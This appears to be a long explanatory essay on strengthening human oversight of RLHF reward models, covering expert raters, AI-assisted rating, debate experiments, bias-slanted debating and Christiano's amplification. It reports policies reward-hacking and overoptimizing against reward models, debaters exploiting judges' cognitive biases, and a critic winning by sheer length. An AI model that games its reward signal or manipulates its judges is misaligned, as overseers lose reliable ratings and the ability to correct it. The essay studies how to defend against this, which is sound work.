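A reward model gives an output the same score whether it comes first or millionth. People get bored, tired and distracted, which Goldberg thought was the main source of their inconsistency. The model's consistency helps only when raters' tiredness has nothing to do with the output. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, tangled programs led raters to give up on reading the code. If this regularly leads raters to approve tangled programs, a reward model will learn to score them highly too.

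Nobody can pay, threaten or befriend a reward model. But, as in Christiano's example of the bribe, a network that predicts its raters accurately will still output the answer they would give if bribed.

A policy can also get far more scores from a reward model than from people, perhaps millions in a single training run. In the worked example, this isn't always bad. With normal errors, a perfect copy choosing from a million outputs finds one worth 3.44, while a single rater choosing from 100 finds one worth 1.45. With heavy-tailed shared errors, choosing from a million outputs makes the result worse. Anyone who has the network's weights can also calculate which changes to an output raise its score fastest, as attackers of image classifiers do.

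Repeating a question can expose a human rater's mistake but not a copy's. In the worked example, the output that one rater picks from 100 gets an average score of 4.34 from that rater but would get only 2.90 from a second rater, because the random error that helped it win doesn't repeat. The perfect copy gives its own pick 3.55 every time. A policy that finds an error in a reward model can therefore exploit it for the rest of training, whereas an output that benefited from one rater's random error probably won't benefit from the next rater's.

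Suppose each of 1,000 raters has a weakness that no other rater shares. A trick that adds 10 points to one rater's score adds only 0.01 points to the average, so training does little to reinforce it. If the reward model itself has a weakness worth 10 points, every instance shares it, so a trick that exploits it earns all 10 points every time. Developers can restore some variety by training several reward models, though large models tend to make similar mistakes even when different companies build them.

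One advantage of identical instances is that a successful refit corrects a known flaw in all of them at once. A developer who discovers that human raters keep missing invented citations has to retrain each person and then check that they have started looking the citations up.

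## Imitating raters who have more time or help

Averaging removes the mistakes that raters make by chance, but it leaves the ones they share. Developers can also try to make a reward model harder to fool than ordinary raters by training it on better judgments. They collect a limited number of judgments from people with plenty of time or good help, fit the reward model to those, and use it to score millions of outputs, which would be too many for people to judge as carefully.

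Let H* be the judgment people reach under the better conditions, h* its largest error, and e* the largest gap between the reward model and H*. By the earlier argument, choosing by the reward model loses at most 2h* + 2e* of true quality, while choosing by ordinary raters loses at most 2h. The reward model therefore has the better guarantee whenever h* + e* is smaller than h. In the earlier example, where hurried raters' errors reach 2 points and careful raters' errors reach half a point, a reward model that imitates the careful raters has the better guarantee as long as it differs from them by less than 1.5 points.

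The reward model should now be compared with the best available judgment instead of the average paid rater, and it should lose no more than that judgment would under the same search. The best available judgment comes from the most reliable procedure that developers can run often enough to train on, so the standard rises whenever someone finds a better procedure.

### Experts without a time limit

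The simplest procedure is to hire people who know the subject and let them take as long as they need. Suppose a quick rating costs $1 and a careful one takes an expert an hour and costs $100. A budget of $100,000 buys 100,000 quick ratings or 1,000 careful ones. The careful ones have a smaller h*, but the network has to generalize much further from only 1,000 examples, so e* grows. Developers could fit the reward model to quick ratings first and refit it on the expert ones, but it would then keep the quick raters' mistakes wherever no expert rating contradicts them.

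More time doesn't guarantee better judgment. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of collecting ratings and found that people who spent much longer on a question were not consistently more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, even a reward model trained on untimed ratings didn't make the policy more accurate.

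Experts also disagree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed AI model reveals about whether a different model is scheming. If experts disagree about such a question, a reward model will learn something like their average opinion, and it's unclear why that average should be right.

### Raters with an AI assistant

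An AI critic points out possible flaws in an output, and the rater decides whether they are real. This should help most when a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, raters approved many broken programs because their few tests missed the bugs. If a critic had supplied a failing test, the raters could have run it to confirm the bug.

Raters may also accept the assistant's mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured this with 416 online raters, who made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or a model was lying. Three raters answered each question in each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer. Some raters worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from the model Claude Sonnet, in random order and without being told how confident it was. In a third condition,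 Google's Gemini divided the question into steps and filled in the ones it was confident about.

| Help given | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the AI model was wrong | Change where the AI model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet wrong), 36.2% (Gemini wrong) | – |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Steps partly filled in by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

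Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the raters became much worse at catching the model's errors. Raters working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. With Sonnet's help, that share fell to about 7%. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy dropped from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with the filled-in steps.

This harms a reward model more than the small change in overall accuracy suggests. If the policy comes from the same family as the assistant, it will tend to make the assistant's mistakes, which are the ones assisted raters miss most often. The reward model then learns from human judgments that overlook those mistakes.

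Part of the problem was probably the kind of help. When Sonnet's favorite candidate was wrong and another was right, the raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. On questions about world cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the steps, so raters mostly reviewed its work. Neither method was a critic. Shi and colleagues also caution that their comparisons don't establish that the help caused the differences, which varied a lot by task. Accuracy was more than 30 points higher with either kind of help on questions about fairness, but 26.3 points lower with candidate answers on a set of factual questions.

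Other kinds of help may preserve more of the raters' independence. Jain and colleagues, in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), gave fact-checkers an AI assistant on claims where the AI was less confident and less accurate than they were. Shi and colleagues report that these raters relied on the assistant more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. They also suggest asking raters to make their own judgment before seeing any advice. A critic designed this way would show the rater the failing test but not give its own opinion of the program.

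### Judging a debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is easier to refute than to defend, so the judge can reach the right verdict on a question too hard to answer alone. To use debate for RLHF, developers would have one system argue that an output is good and the other that it is bad, then train the reward model using the verdicts as ratings.

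Ordinary RLHF is closer to consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Debate helped less in other settings. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) notes that short debates did not help people answer questions about long passages, and that debate helped more reliably when the debaters could read a source text hidden from the judge.

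Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as "mirror life". Participants chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

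Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply that only about 90 people judged a debate, so the 57.6% figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs, but the typical judge was still far from reliable, since guessing would give 50%.

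When the researchers grouped participants and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Verdicts from people who were at least 75% sure were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts. A developer could therefore train only on confident verdicts, but would have to discard most of the data.

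AI judges benefited much less. Of eight models that judged the debates without assigned beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and several got worse. None had been trained on human verdicts, so they are poor stand-ins for a reward model that has been. Still, a network may not respond to a debate the way a person does.

### Whether cognitive biases sway the judge

A debater could exploit judges' systematic errors. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this in October 2026 with four detective stories whose culprits were known. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers generated one plain debate per story and 64 versions in which one side argued in a style meant to exploit one of four known biases. The evidence stayed the same, and the side using that style was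 equally likely to be honest or dishonest. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

The slanted style shifted verdicts toward its side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If 55% of judges picked the culprit in a plain debate, about 46% would do so when the case against the innocent suspect was slanted. The estimates for the individual biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

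The true effect could be smaller or larger than the one measured. The researchers kept only slanted debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges toward the slanted side and none away from it, so they probably selected unusually effective ones. But the debaters were following written instructions, and a system trained against human judges over millions of debates might find styles that work much better.

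The 30% of judges who correctly identified the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the slant may have helped them resist it, but the causation could run the other way, because people who already disbelieve a speaker may be quicker to call that speaker biased. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists that direct them to the evidence behind each argument, a remedy that reduced variation among courtroom judges.

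Defenders of debate can also point out that only one side was slanted. If two copies of the same model debate, both can learn the same tricks, and the effects may partly cancel. No one in this study judged a debate with two slanted sides. The effects would cancel only if the tricks worked equally well for true and false claims, and a debater with a weak case has more reason to rely on them.

### Debate under training pressure

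Those experiments tested judges on debates that had not been optimized against them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy against an AI judge instead of a person. The policy solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the judge, a smaller, weaker model that stayed fixed, decided whether each solution was right. In the debate version, the same policy network also learned to act as a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

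Without the critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the solutions got worse, the usual pattern of overoptimization. With the critic, the judge kept roughly its earlier accuracy for much longer, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held there, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training on the correct answers. When the researchers weakened the judge further, letting the policy rebut the critic made up for much of the loss.

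This is the most encouraging evidence for debate, because the policy searched hard for the judge's weaknesses and the protection lasted. But it lasted only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favored. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Mathematics also gives a judge more to check than most subjects do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison across four oversight games found debate worked best at a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

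### Amplification

Amplification, an approach that Paul Christiano developed, builds the help out of the model itself. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes the overseer as a person who delegates parts of a task to machine-learned assistants. One cycle goes like this:

1. A model learns to imitate a person who works alone on each question for, say, 15 minutes.
2. The person answers new questions with many copies of that model to consult.
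3. A new model learns to imitate the person together with the copies.
4. The person now consults copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the person consults ten copies each time. The model from the first step represents one quarter-hour of human work, and the next four represent 11, 111, 1,111 and 11,111 quarter-hours. After four rounds, each answer would represent about 2,800 hours of work, more than a year of full-time work, although the person never spent more than 15 minutes on a training example. If the answers are ratings, the result is a reward model that imitates a judgment no rater would have time to make.

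Errors can grow just as fast. Suppose each copy makes a new mistake 1% of the time, and any mistake from an assistant spoils the final answer unless the person catches it.

| Rounds | Quarter-hours behind each answer | Wrong answers if the person catches none of the assistants' mistakes | Wrong answers if the person misses 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 11 | 10.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 111 | 67% | 1.7% |
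| 3 | 1,111 | over 99.9% | 1.9% |

With ten assistants, errors stay under control if the person misses fewer than about one in ten of the assistants' mistakes. Shi and colleagues' raters would not have come close to meeting this condition, since they were wrong on about four in five of the questions that the assisting model got wrong.

### Splitting the question so that no one sees it all

Christiano also worried about inputs that reliably turn an overseer against the task, such as a clever argument for sabotage. In *Universality and security amplification* he calls such an input an attack. A group of copies of one person can outvote a copy that misbehaves by chance, but voting doesn't help against an attack, because the error is systematic: an argument that persuades one copy will persuade them all.

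Christiano's proposal relies on the idea that very simple inputs can't contain an attack. A group would break each question into pieces and send each piece to a different copy, so no copy would read the whole. Suppose a policy writes a medical answer in a confident, reassuring tone. One copy checks whether the stated dose matches a reference work, and another checks whether two drugs interact. Neither sees the reassuring prose, so it can't sway them.

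To make this precise, Christiano imagines a well-meaning person who thinks up questions at random. If μ(Q) is the probability of producing question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

In base-2 logarithms, a question that turns up once in 100 million draws has a complexity of about 27 bits. The plan works if the simplest attack on a person is more complex than the questions that are too simple to split further. The group can then answer a question as complex as that attack without any member seeing a question that complex, so an attack on the group must be more complex still. A group made of such groups would be even harder to attack.

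Pieces are usually simpler than the question they came from because many questions share them. "When did this happen?" could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. Christiano supposed that half of the random draws come from picking a larger question and then one of its N pieces. A piece is then simpler than its parent if the parent accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the probability of all the questions that could have produced the piece. With 16 pieces, each piece must leave out about 5 bits of information about the whole question. Christiano was sure that a better definition of complexity existed.

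Developers could test whether the simple questions are safe. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million a year. Christiano guessed that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a team could check the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He felt fairly safe relying on a set of that size and quite unsafe with one of 10^30. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* translates the range between these two sizes into roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English.

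An overseer limited to so little text loses abilities that depend on seeing the whole. Wei Dai gives the example of translation, a skill that good translators can't explain as a set of rules and can use only by reading the sentence. If nobody may read the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the system can only offer advice such as consulting a dictionary. In principle, a table listing one person's answer to every permitted question could replace the overseer. A reward model would likewise lose the ability to judge tone, whether an argument is coherent, and whether an answer misleads by what it leaves out.

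Christiano accepts this loss. He hopes that enough limited overseers could still solve hard problems together and learn to safely use outside experts, such as human translators. He has also tried a game in which two debaters dispute what an image shows, breaking their claims into simpler ones until the judge needs to look at only one pixel. After three rounds, he believed the honest player could win quite easily. Related theoretical work, such as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), studies debates that split a complex problem into simpler ones for the judge.

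In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky doubts that combining safe parts makes a safe system. He recalls Christiano describing people who each live for a single day and pass messages along while nobody understands the whole task. Christiano's example of how this could go wrong is a group that asks what the user wants, and then which action best satisfies that description. Both questions look harmless, but the combined system would pursue any mistakes in the description. Christiano thinks a careful person could avoid such traps only with a better theory of what causes them.

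### Errors that survive better conditions

Extra time and help don't remove a bias that every rater has. One way to address this is to have raters make many small checks that a person can do reliably. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in doing the check. If those rates are 30% and 5%, a false claim gets through one check at most 35% of the time and through five independent checks at most about 0.5% of the time. But if one false claim in 20 exploits a weakness that defeats every check, adding checks can't bring the rate below 5%.

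A reward model that imitates better judges still adds the usual errors of a reward model, and these cost more to fix because each correction needs another careful judgment. At $100 per judgment, the corrections in the earlier toy example would cost $6,600 if the reward model generalized well and $100,000 if it didn't. If exploits combined and each variant needed its own correction, the corrections would cost about $105 million.

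Developers don't need an expert for every correction, though. Ordinary raters can reject gibberish and padding as well as a specialist can, so developers could use them to catch exploits that fool only the reward model and save experts for outputs that ordinary raters approve. Developers would have to send experts a random sample of those outputs, because neither the raters nor a reward model trained on their ratings would flag the bad ones.
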